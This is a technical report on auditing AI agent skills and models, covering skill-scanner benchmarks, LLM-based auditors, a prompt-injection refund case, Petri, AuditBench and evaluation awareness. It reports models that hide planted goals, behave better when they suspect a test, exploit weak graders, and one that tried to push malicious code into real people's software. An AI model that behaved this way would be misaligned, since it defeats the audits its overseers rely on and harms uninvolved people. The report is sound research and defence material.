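### CatchBench and the flag-everything baseline

YARA's recall of 91% looks impressive until one compares it with a program that flags every skill without reading any. That program has a recall of 100%. Its precision equals the base rate *p*, so its F1 is

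F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With 80 malicious skills among 140, this comes to 0.73. Cisco's rules score 0.79 and YARA scores 0.72, slightly worse than flagging everything.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this baseline to rules for agent configurations. They collected 1,187 configurations that together grant 6,734 capabilities, such as permission to use a particular tool. The agents' tasks did not need 2,893 of these capabilities (43%), so flagging every capability as unneeded scores 0.601.

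The main entry combines five rules based on OWASP's guidance and flags a capability if any of them does. It scores 0.654. The gain of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.077) is probably real but small. The combined rules found 91% of the unneeded capabilities at a precision of 51%. From those two figures, I calculate that they flagged about 5,150 capabilities in all, including roughly two thirds of those the tasks needed.

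One rule looks for signs that an agent could raise its own privileges. Its flags were correct 81% of the time, but it found only 1% of the unneeded capabilities. Another rule compares the subject of a tool with the subject of the task. It found 80% of the unneeded capabilities, but its flags were correct only 54% of the time. Combining rules catches more unneeded capabilities but also produces more false alarms.

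### Why the pooled score misleads

The 1,187 configurations come from six sources, and the scores differ greatly between them:

| Source | How *CatchBench* decided what was unneeded | Share unneeded | F1, flag everything | F1, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | Two language models agreed | 24% | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflows | Two language models agreed | 8% | 0.154 | 0.411 |
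| MCP servers | Two language models agreed | 49% | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent test cases | Attackers' tools count as unneeded | 60% | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent runs | The agent did not use it in one run | 40% | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Invented configurations | Researchers added it | 62% | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All | Mixed | 43% | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On MCP servers and SWE-agent runs, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. On n8n workflows, they have their lowest F1 score but their largest gain over that baseline, because so few capabilities there are unneeded. F1 alone is therefore a misleading way to compare how much the rules help on each source.

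Configuration size also distorts the pooled score, because the score counts capabilities rather than configurations. One MCP server offers 622 tools, more than all 219 n8n workflows combined. MCP servers make up 12% of the configurations but 45% of the capabilities.

Another problem with the InjecAgent score of 0.961 is that, in every configuration from that source, the first capability listed is the one the task needs and the rest are unneeded. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that keeps the first item and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions, scores a perfect 1.000 there but 0.106 on n8n. A high score on InjecAgent may therefore reflect how the data was assembled more than how well a method would judge a real agent.

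The labels are also uncertain. An agent may need a tool that it did not use in one run. Zhao and colleagues consider the CrewAI and n8n results the most informative about the methods, but the labelling models agreed only moderately on those two sources.

The test is still useful, and its scores are easy to reproduce. Zhao, who also led the work on *CatchBench*, reports that a rerun in a fresh installation gave identical output. But a buyer who sees only "F1 of 0.654" can't tell whether the rules would help with her own agents. She should ask for the result on the source most like her agents, along with the score from flagging everything.

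### Gaps between skill scanners

If different scanners have different rules, running several should leave fewer gaps. Skill marketplaces already run several. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examined how far the scanners' reports overlap.

Gao and colleagues compared reports from four scanners on 386 skills from public marketplaces, and from three scanners on 317 skills that an earlier project had labelled malicious. Some of these scanners can use language models as well as rules. Each scanner has its own names for threats, so the researchers translated the reports into a common list of mechanisms, such as running code or tampering with the packages a skill depends on. They counted each mechanism once per skill.

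In the marketplace group, 618 of 773 reported mechanisms (79.9%) came from only one scanner, as did 682 of 828 (82.4%) among the malicious skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), an earlier study of 67,453 skills, similarly found that 81.9% of flags came from a single scanner.

One skill for sending voice messages passes an access token to a script. One scanner reported this as a serious risk and advised blocking the skill. A second scanner approved it but noted that it lacked a warning to users, and two more approved it without mentioning the token.

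These percentages measure disagreement, not miss rates. If only one of four scanners reports a mechanism, the other three may have missed it, or the one may have raised a false alarm. Scanners also sometimes give the same finding different names. Gao and colleagues describe a command that downloads and runs a program, which one scanner classed as a supply-chain attack and another as data theft. It still counted as two mechanisms after translation.

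Adding scanners widens the range of reports. Of all the mechanisms reported by the four marketplace scanners, the most productive scanner supplied 72.3%, and a second one raised the total to 91.5%. But these figures exclude any threat that all four missed, and Gao and colleagues warn that scanners which look for similar mechanisms may also miss similar threats.

To measure what a scanner misses, someone has to decide independently which skills are a problem. *SkillAudit* (2026) did this by planting 186 risks in 29 skills, and its rule-based scanner found 90.9% of the risks. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used 180 existing skills from the registry of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and had two people judge each skill without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The registry's rule-based scanner had flagged only 21.7% of the skills they thought deserved a closer look.

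The two studies used different scanners, and Xiong and Zhang's reviewers counted any concern that warranted human review, not just malice. Still, experts who plant risks and people who write rules probably both choose kinds of risk they already know, and the risks in real skills fit those kinds less often.

Xiong and Zhang's scanner rarely raised a false alarm, and about 75% of its flags were right. Its passes were much less informative. The published rates imply that about 34% of the skills it passed deserved review, compared with about 39% of all the skills in the group studied.

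## Assessments in which a language model weighs the evidence

An auditor has to find out what a skill is for and where it sends a secret key to tell whether it is stealing the key or using it to log in to its own service. A language model can do the reading this requires. In an evidence-based assessment, the model gathers records about the case and weighs them before reaching a verdict.

### The procedure step by step

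Suppose the online shop wants to install a skill that translates customers' messages. The skill reads a secret key from the shop's settings and sends it to an outside address.

The automated auditor first collects the skill's instructions, code, configuration files and public description. It should keep exact copies, because the seller may change the skill later.

It then proposes a possible problem, for instance that the skill sends the shop's key to someone who should not have it. The proposal has to be specific enough that evidence could refute it. "The skill looks suspicious" is too vague.

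Next, the auditor looks for evidence for and against the proposal. Code that puts the key into an outgoing message supports it. A description that names a translation company counts against it if the outside address belongs to that company. An auditor that looks only for supporting evidence will find some in most useful skills, since they read files and contact services.

For each piece of evidence, the auditor cites the file and line and quotes the exact words. Language models sometimes invent quotations, which ordinary code can catch by searching the cited file for the quoted words.

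Finally, the auditor gives a verdict or reports that the evidence is insufficient. For example, if the skill reads the address from a file that the seller has not supplied, the records fit an honest translator and a thief equally well.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor that checks skills using compact language models, which are small enough to run on a company's own machines. Fixed rules first extract anything sensitive from the skill. The model reads the skill's description and lists the capabilities that the stated purpose should require. Ordinary code attaches the surrounding lines to each extracted item. The model then judges whether the purpose explains the behaviour, whether the files contain an innocent explanation, and how serious the remaining risk is.

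Ou and colleagues tested the auditor on 4,506 skills, 2,863 of them malicious, removing each step in turn to see which mattered. The complete procedure had an F1 of 0.966. Without the step that works out the skill's purpose, F1 fell to 0.451 because the auditor caught only 29% of the malicious skills, though almost everything it flagged was malicious. F1 was 0.485 without the rule-based extraction and 0.743 without the surrounding lines. Flagging every skill would have given an F1 of 0.78, so the auditor did worse than that when any one of the three steps was removed.

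### One model call or several steps

The simplest alternative is a single model call. Somebody pastes the whole skill into a prompt and asks whether the skill is malicious. The model then has to find the relevant lines, connect them and judge them in one pass.

Ou and colleagues compared their procedure with single calls, using five compact models and three collections of skills. The procedure had the higher F1 in all 15 combinations, by 9.2 to 73.6 percentage points. Single calls generally raised few false alarms but missed many malicious skills.

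Compact models may need more help than large ones. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, made a similar comparison with a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their method, BIV for short, compares what a skill declares with what it does. It describes both in terms of 29 capabilities, such as deleting files or transmitting credentials. If *D* is the set of capabilities that the skill declares and *A* is the set that its code and instructions contain, there are two kinds of mismatch:

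undeclared capabilities = *A* \ *D* (in *A* but not in *D*)

unused declarations = *D* \ *A* (in *D* but not in *A*)

For example, if the translation skill declares network access and file reading, but its code uses the network and deletes files, the deletion is undeclared and the file-reading declaration is unused.

To find *D*, a program reads the structured fields of the description and a language model reads the prose. To find *A*, code analysers trace data through the skill's programs and a model reads the skill's instructions. The model must support each capability it reports with a quotation, and BIV discards any claim whose quotation is not in the skill. This check rejected 5.7% of the model's claims, including some that were probably true but misquoted.

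A mismatch is weak evidence of malice. Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, and at least 80% had a mismatch. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversights such as poor documentation, but this is an estimate because nobody checked the intent behind the mismatches by hand.

BIV therefore passes the skill and the evidence to a judge model, which classifies the skill as malicious or safe. A fixed rule can change the verdict, but only from safe to malicious. It does so when the evidence puts the skill's risk at "high" or "critical" on a preset scale.

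### The test on 906 skills

Wu and colleagues tested three methods on 404 malicious and 502 benign skills: the behavioural-analysis part of Cisco's rule-based scanner, a single call to Claude Opus 4.6, and BIV with the same model as its judge. The last column of the table covers only the real-world pool, which contains 44 malicious skills that people had found in public and 410 benign ones.

| Method | Malicious skills caught, of 404 | Benign skills flagged, of 502 | F1, all skills | F1, real-world pool |
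|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 140 | 91 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Single model call | 278 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| BIV | 375 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The rules caught 140 malicious skills and missed 264, a recall of 0.35. They also flagged 91 benign skills, a false-positive rate of 18.1%. Of their 231 flags, 61% were correct. Flagging all 906 skills would have given an F1 of 0.62, compared with the rules' 0.44.

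The single call made the opposite kind of error, raising only three false alarms but missing 126 malicious skills, nearly a third of the total.

BIV and the single call disagreed on 109 skills. BIV was right about 99 of them and the single call about the other 10. However, 67 of the 99 came from one group of skills, in which Wu and colleagues had generated the malicious ones with a published attack method. In the real-world pool of 454 skills, BIV caught 28 malicious skills and the single call caught 14, but BIV also flagged ten benign skills, compared with two for the single call. BIV was therefore right about six more skills in that pool. Most registries would probably accept eight more false alarms to catch 14 more malicious skills, but the advantage is much narrower than the 99-to-10 split suggests.

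The real-world pool is also small, with only 44 malicious skills, so the 95% interval for BIV's recall runs from about 49% to 76%. Wu and colleagues started from a list of 157 malicious skills, could retrieve only 56, and removed 12 that seemed to be mislabelled. Recall also depended heavily on the judge. BIV caught 38 of the 44 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference as large as the gap between BIV and the single call.

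One disagreement involved a skill for editing presentations. A single line in a 38-kilobyte file decoded and ran a hidden program that tried every 30 seconds to give a remote attacker control of the machine. The single call passed the skill with a stated confidence of 0.95. BIV's judge also passed it, even though its evidence pointed to that line, and only the fixed rule produced the right verdict. Wu and colleagues credit BIV's advantage to the structured evidence and the overriding rule together. They did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much the evidence improved the model's own judgement.

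### Using rule matches as leads

BIV lets a strong enough rule-based finding settle the verdict. *The Devil Wears Markdown* reports high false-alarm rates in its tests of existing scanners and describes a design in which a rule match gives the language model something to investigate but does not count as proof that a skill is malicious. The design uses 58,674 rules, drawn from general collections for detecting malware and hidden backdoors.

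The model also receives evidence from a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent tries the skill for up to five minutes with harmless data. Other programs record its processes, network traffic and file changes. The agent skips dangerous actions and notes what it skipped. If the agent reports that it refused to send a password, this does not show that the skill sent one. But if the skill's own files contain the instruction to send it, that instruction counts as evidence of intent.

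A planning model assigns questions to smaller models, and an evaluating model weighs their answers and cites evidence for its verdict. If the case is still unresolved after three rounds, it goes to a person. None of the 140 test skills had to be sent to a person.

The researchers varied the evidence but kept the same models:

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
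|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Models that read only the skill's files scored slightly below the 0.73 that comes from flagging every skill. Adding rule matches without sandbox records nearly halved the number of malicious skills they caught. The researchers did not establish why, but the models may have treated a list of only weak matches as a sign that a skill was safe. When the models also had the sandbox records, the rule matches helped them catch five more malicious skills without any new false alarms.

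Adding a language model to a scanner does not always improve it. With a small model switched on, Cisco's scanner also caught 68 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones, up from 33 with rules alone. The new design used a much larger model for planning and for the final verdict, which may explain part of its advantage over Cisco's scanner.

### Letting code make the decision

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The language model proposes and judges, and ordinary code checks the quotations and makes the final decision.

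Their auditor looks for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody tries to change what an agent does by planting text where the agent will read it. The auditor reviews each consequential action just before the agent carries it out and either allows or blocks it.

In one test, an agent processing refunds had records showing that the shop had already refunded an order. An attacker had added a note to a tool's response, claiming that the refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, accepted the note, and refunded $3,612.59 a second time.

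The auditor handles the pending refund as follows. The model first lists what the user asked for, with quotations from the request. It then divides the action into parts, such as the amount, the recipient and the claim that the earlier refund failed. For each part, it cites the passage that supplied the content and any passage that led the agent to act on it. Code checks these quotations and selects the parts that depend on a source an attacker could have altered. The model judges the selected parts, and code applies a fixed rule to its answers. In simplified form, the code blocks the action if all of the following hold for the same part:

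- the quoted passage is in the source;
- the user's request does not justify using it in this way;
- it makes a material difference to the action;
- the source had no authority to direct the agent, or another record contradicts it.

The auditor blocked the payment because the payment record still listed the order as refunded, which contradicted the note. It allowed the two legitimate refunds in the same run. The code makes the final decision, but that decision depends on the model's answers about justification, importance and contradiction.

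Liu and colleagues tested the auditor on 3,112 actions by two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It should have blocked 1,140 of them. These are the results with two different models inside the auditor:

| Model in the auditor | Actions by | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
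| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.9% | 14.0% |

The decision rule was the same in all four rows, so a fixed rule does not make the verdicts independent of the model. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the procedure with a single call to the same models, so their results can't show how much of the performance comes from the procedure.

The researchers tested parts of the rule by recomputing the decisions from the models' stored answers. Removing the requirement that the effect be material raised the rate of wrongful blocks by 9 to 11 percentage points. Removing the search for contradictions lowered the share of harmful actions blocked by 8 to 27 points. A cruder rule that blocked every action with any input from a source that could be altered would have stopped at least 84% of the legitimate actions, because agents constantly use such sources in ordinary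 work.

Removing the quotation check made little difference. With GPT-5.5 the rates did not change, and with Claude Sonnet 5 wrongful blocks rose by less than one percentage point. The models probably invented few quotations that affected a decision. The check still helps human reviewers, who can go straight to a cited passage knowing that it exists.

Liu and colleagues excluded 17 further Codex actions from the test because the records did not show enough of what happened to the files afterwards to verify the effect of the proposed action. The provisional label was "block" for 14 of them and "pass" for three. The researchers fixed this exclusion rule before they scored any auditor, which guards against dropping cases because they would spoil the results.

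Excluding such cases is reasonable in a test, because nobody can score a verdict without knowing the right answer. In a real audit, the same cases would need a verdict or an explicit "unknown". Liu and colleagues' auditor has an "unknown" status, but it means the model repeatedly produced unusable output, and the test counts it as a pass.

### When the citation is right and the conclusion is wrong

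A program that checks a quotation can establish that the words appear in the source. It can't establish that they support the conclusion.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a harmless skill for looking up research that an auditor classified as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. The skill's instructions include a command that downloads an installation script from the supplier's website and runs it, and its code sends a secret key to the service that needs it. The auditor cited both passages correctly, but it had also found evidence against its verdict. Its report included a finding, with a stated confidence of 100, that the installation command was ordinary set-up, and the sandbox score was below the threshold for malware.

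Reviewers can also disagree about what a passage shows. Wu and colleagues asked two other language models to check a sample of the capabilities that BIV had reported. One upheld 74% and the other 49%. Two people who checked 150 mismatches were more favourable. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of these, depending on how their disagreements are counted.

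An auditor's apparent errors can result from the criteria used to score it. In one group of Liu and colleagues' tests, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but a skill instructed it to write one. With GPT-5.5, the auditor blocked 86 of the 91 actions in this group that the researchers had labelled as passes, each time citing the user's prohibition. The researchers counted these as wrongful blocks because no attacker had caused the actions, but a customer who wanted the agent to obey her would probably call many of them correct.

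### Four kinds of result

A choice between only "malicious" and "benign" doesn't allow for missing evidence. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a prototype auditor from July 2026 that sorts its results into four kinds. The paper is concerned with agents that office staff build for themselves. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, somebody asked how anyone would notice if such an agent stopped working properly, and nobody could answer.

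The prototype is a customised version of ChatGPT. It reads a description of the agent and whatever configuration records and transcripts the owner supplies. From these it derives a list of conditions for the agent to be ready for use, such as access to its source documents and a named owner, and checks them against the evidence. Levy and Berger do not define the four kinds of result formally. The examples below show how they might apply to the shop:

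| Evidence status | Possible case at the shop |
|---|---|
| Confirmed finding | A transcript shows that the order-lookup tool returned an error |
| Reproducible risk | Test callers can repeatedly get the agent to skip the identity check |
| Unknown | No record shows whether the agent's copy of the returns policy is current |
| Check not applicable | The audit includes a check on scheduled runs, but this agent has no schedule |

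The distinction between an unknown and a pass matters most. If the auditor reported "no problem found" for the returns policy, the shop would reasonably assume that somebody had confirmed it was current. With "unknown", the owner learns which record to look for. The prototype also recommends a next step, here a test of how up to date the source is.

Levy and Berger wrote down the expected result for each of six scenarios before testing the prototype on them, and all six results matched. Four scenarios contained a plain fault, such as a missing document or an agent without an owner, and the other two had insufficient evidence. The published results include no reproducible risks or inapplicable checks, so they do not show whether the prototype can recognise either.

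Levy and Berger's test shows only that the prototype can produce sensible results in simple cases, since they wrote both the scenarios and the answers. They state that it does not estimate how many problems the auditor finds or how often it raises false alarms. They also note that the auditor may itself degrade when its model or tools change, and it has no automatic check for this.

### Choosing between rules and evidence-based assessment

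*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the least expensive method that can produce the evidence a claim requires. Pattern matching is enough to identify a software version with a known flaw. Checking whether a tool's description agrees with its code requires interpreting both. Some weaknesses appear only when an auditor interacts with the running agent, and measuring how often a model resists attacks requires many trials.

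| | Rule-based checks | Evidence-based assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Known threat with a fixed trace | Well suited | Usually unnecessary, and may miss a line in a long file |
| New threat | Misses it unless it resembles an old one | Can find it, with no guarantee |
| Meaning depends on context | Many misses or false alarms | Better suited, if the model receives the context |
| Repeatability | Same answer on the same input | Answer may change between runs or models |
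| Time per skill in Ou and colleagues' tests | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds | 7 to 97 seconds |

Yang and colleagues say that rules raise almost no false alarms on the flaws they encode. That is plausible for rules that identify a faulty software version, but much less so for rules applied to agent skills. Even in their own scanner, 87 of 1,443 vulnerability rules flag software without checking its version.

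The difference in time becomes large across a whole registry. One machine checking 49,943 skills in sequence would need about four hours at 0.3 seconds per skill, and about 16 days at 27 seconds per skill, which is roughly the speed of Ou and colleagues' auditor. Auditing every action takes even more computation. Liu and colleagues' auditor typically made three or four model calls per action and processed more than 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

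Repeatability is harder to quantify because Wu and colleagues and *The Devil Wears Markdown* both report single runs, which don't show how often a second run would change the verdict.

Using rules first and a model second saves money, but if the model reads only the skills that the rules flag, it cannot catch the malicious ones they miss. The rules in Wu and colleagues' test missed 264 of the 404 malicious skills.

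## Automated auditors that test a model's behaviour

An *auditing agent* is a language model that tests another model in situations that have not yet come up and so are missing from code and existing transcripts. It forms a hypothesis about the other model, writes scenarios to test that hypothesis, plays them out over many turns and passes the transcripts to a scoring model.

### How Petri runs an audit

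Petri is an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people at other companies would accept Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, Petri 3.

A run starts from a *seed*, a short plain-language instruction that describes the situation to create. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can add their own. The shop might write, "Pose as a customer whose parcel went to a neighbour, and try to get the neighbour's address." Each seed contains a hypothesis, in this case that the agent gives out addresses to people with a plausible story. Petri will probably miss a weakness that no seed is close to testing.

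The auditor model reads the seed, invents the customer, drafts the standing instructions for the audited system and writes the first message. The audited system replies as it would to any user. If it calls a tool, such as the order lookup, the auditor makes up the result. By default, the conversation can run for up to 30 turns. If the audited system refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The refused attempt is then no longer part of the conversation the audited system receives.

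A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery of the user. It explains each score in writing and cites specific messages that a person can look up.

Rollback lets Petri's auditor keep trying until it elicits bad behaviour, which makes Petri better at finding such behaviour but worse at estimating how common it is. A related tool, Bloom, is meant for measuring one chosen behaviour repeatedly.

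### The auditing game

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to score an auditor against, so researchers use *auditing games*, in which they plant a known flaw in a model and do not tell the auditors what it is. In an early game, the model had a goal it was trained to keep secret, and three of four human teams found it.

In July 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on planted flaws.

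The first, an investigator, played the same hidden-goal game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Working alone, it found the goal in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

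Pooling should help somewhat. If four investigators each have an independent 13% chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. But the outer agent also has to identify the right answer, and runs of the same model tend to fail in the same ways.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The agent's task was much easier than the investigator's because it was told which behaviour to look for.

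The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review. Together, the agent and the reviewer uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal game while developing the investigator. It tried to avoid tuning the investigator to that game, but warns that the 13% and 42% figures may not be representative.

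### What helped in AuditBench

A single game tests an auditor on only one flaw. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, covers 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train each behaviour into a model and two methods to train the model to hide it, which produced 56 models. Some behaviours are obvious, like constant flattery, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everybody else normally.

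The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
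|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an early version of Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model is given raw text instead of a chat and continues it. With the second tool, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

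The investigator exposed the model that flatters Anthropic researchers by using a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. With this tool and a helper, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

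None of the three tools helped overall until a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. Without that second model, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words the tested model would have written anyway.

Some tools made audits worse. An investigator that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. It became better at spotting a model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting one with strong views on animal welfare (37, down from 60). Petri's default seeds at the time dealt mostly with high-stakes sabotage. Steering models towards honesty by altering their internal activity made them confess to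 faults they did not have.

The investigator sometimes reached the wrong answer even with good evidence. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

An auditor may not be able to use the best tools. Petri, for example, leaves prefilling off by default because many of the most capable models no longer allow it.

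### Why the training method mattered

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaved this way, and then told it that it was PRISM-4.

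Both methods worked, but the resulting models often confessed when asked. The researchers therefore collected the confessions, rewrote them to reveal nothing, and trained the models again on the rewritten answers. For half the models, the training also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed less than the others.

Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and shown only the rewritten answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and shown both the rewritten answers and the confessions to avoid. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

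Text completion with a helper found the flawed behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. This is probably because these models have learned sentences that describe the flaw and can produce them when continuing the start of a document. A model trained on conversations has learned to act in a certain way without reading any description of it. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

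Interpretability tools followed the same pattern. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it by three to four points on models that had also been shown which confessions to avoid.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

There are reasons to expect automated auditors to be worse at finding flaws that arise by accident than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that each of their models had narrow extra training for one behaviour. Earlier research found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model. A natural flaw may be spread more widely through the model and leave less for an auditor to notice. Anthropic has a similar reservation about its July 2025 results.

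However, some natural flaws may be easier to find, because a natural flaw may come without any training to conceal it, and some flaws show up in ordinary conversation. The scoring could also have been too harsh. The researchers did not remove the original model's existing faults, so an investigator that reported one of these would have failed the run despite finding a real problem.

Anthropic's third agent found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spiritual themes in long conversations, a behaviour nobody had planted. Findings like this show that the agents can discover natural behaviours, but they can't be used to work out a success rate, because nobody knows how many other behaviours the agents missed.

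*AuditBench* can't show a developer how likely an auditor is to find a flaw in a new model. Changing only the training method moved the success rate from about one half to less than a quarter, and the rate for natural flaws could easily fall outside that range. The benchmark is more useful for comparing tools, provided the comparison holds across training methods, but most of the comparisons did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a single base model for their main results, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

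### Models that suspect a test

Auditing games rely on the model behaving in the game as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than usual, an audit that finds no problems is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose the shop's agent leaks an address in a share *r* of ordinary conversations of some kind. In a share *s* of the auditor's test conversations, the agent suspects a test and changes its behaviour, and in those it leaks at a rate *t*. The auditor can then expect to see leaks at a rate of

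(1 − *s*)*r* + *st*

If *r* is 10%, *s* is 90% and *t* is zero, the auditor sees leaks in 1% of the tests, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. (How much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing at all is a separate statistical problem.)

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

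A model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. The 96% is how often the model had that thought, whereas *s* in the formula is the share of runs in which the thought changed its behaviour. For that test, *s* could be anywhere from zero to roughly 96%.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

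These tests differ from AISI's, so subtracting 43 from 96 would be meaningless. The 43% is also based on a judge's reading of internal signals, and it does not show which way the choice went. A model might have become more careful, or it might have done something harmful because it thought no real person would be hurt. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic published little or nothing on the direction or size of the effect.

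A more direct method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

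This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also differs from letting it guess. The result is still worrying for auditors. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, which looks like a large improvement in honesty. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often.

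AISI and Anthropic have had a similar disagreement over Mythos 5. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the model tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. If they behaved better because they realised this, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

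Bad behaviour in a test is harder to discount than good behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

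### Making tests more realistic

If models behave differently because a test looks artificial, one remedy is to make the test look real. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against evaluation awareness. Petri 3 has an optional filter for unrealistic messages from the auditor. An add-on called Dish runs the audited model with the instructions and harness it has in real use.

These measures may not be enough. Ivanov, who developed a different kind of test from recorded sessions, found that Petri's measures worked well against awareness that models put into words, but another detection method still showed a problem. The subject of a test can also give it away, since Anthropic found that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for evaluations. Ivanov considers that kind of mistake tolerable because a model that always expects a test, even in ordinary use, has no separate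 test behaviour to show an auditor.

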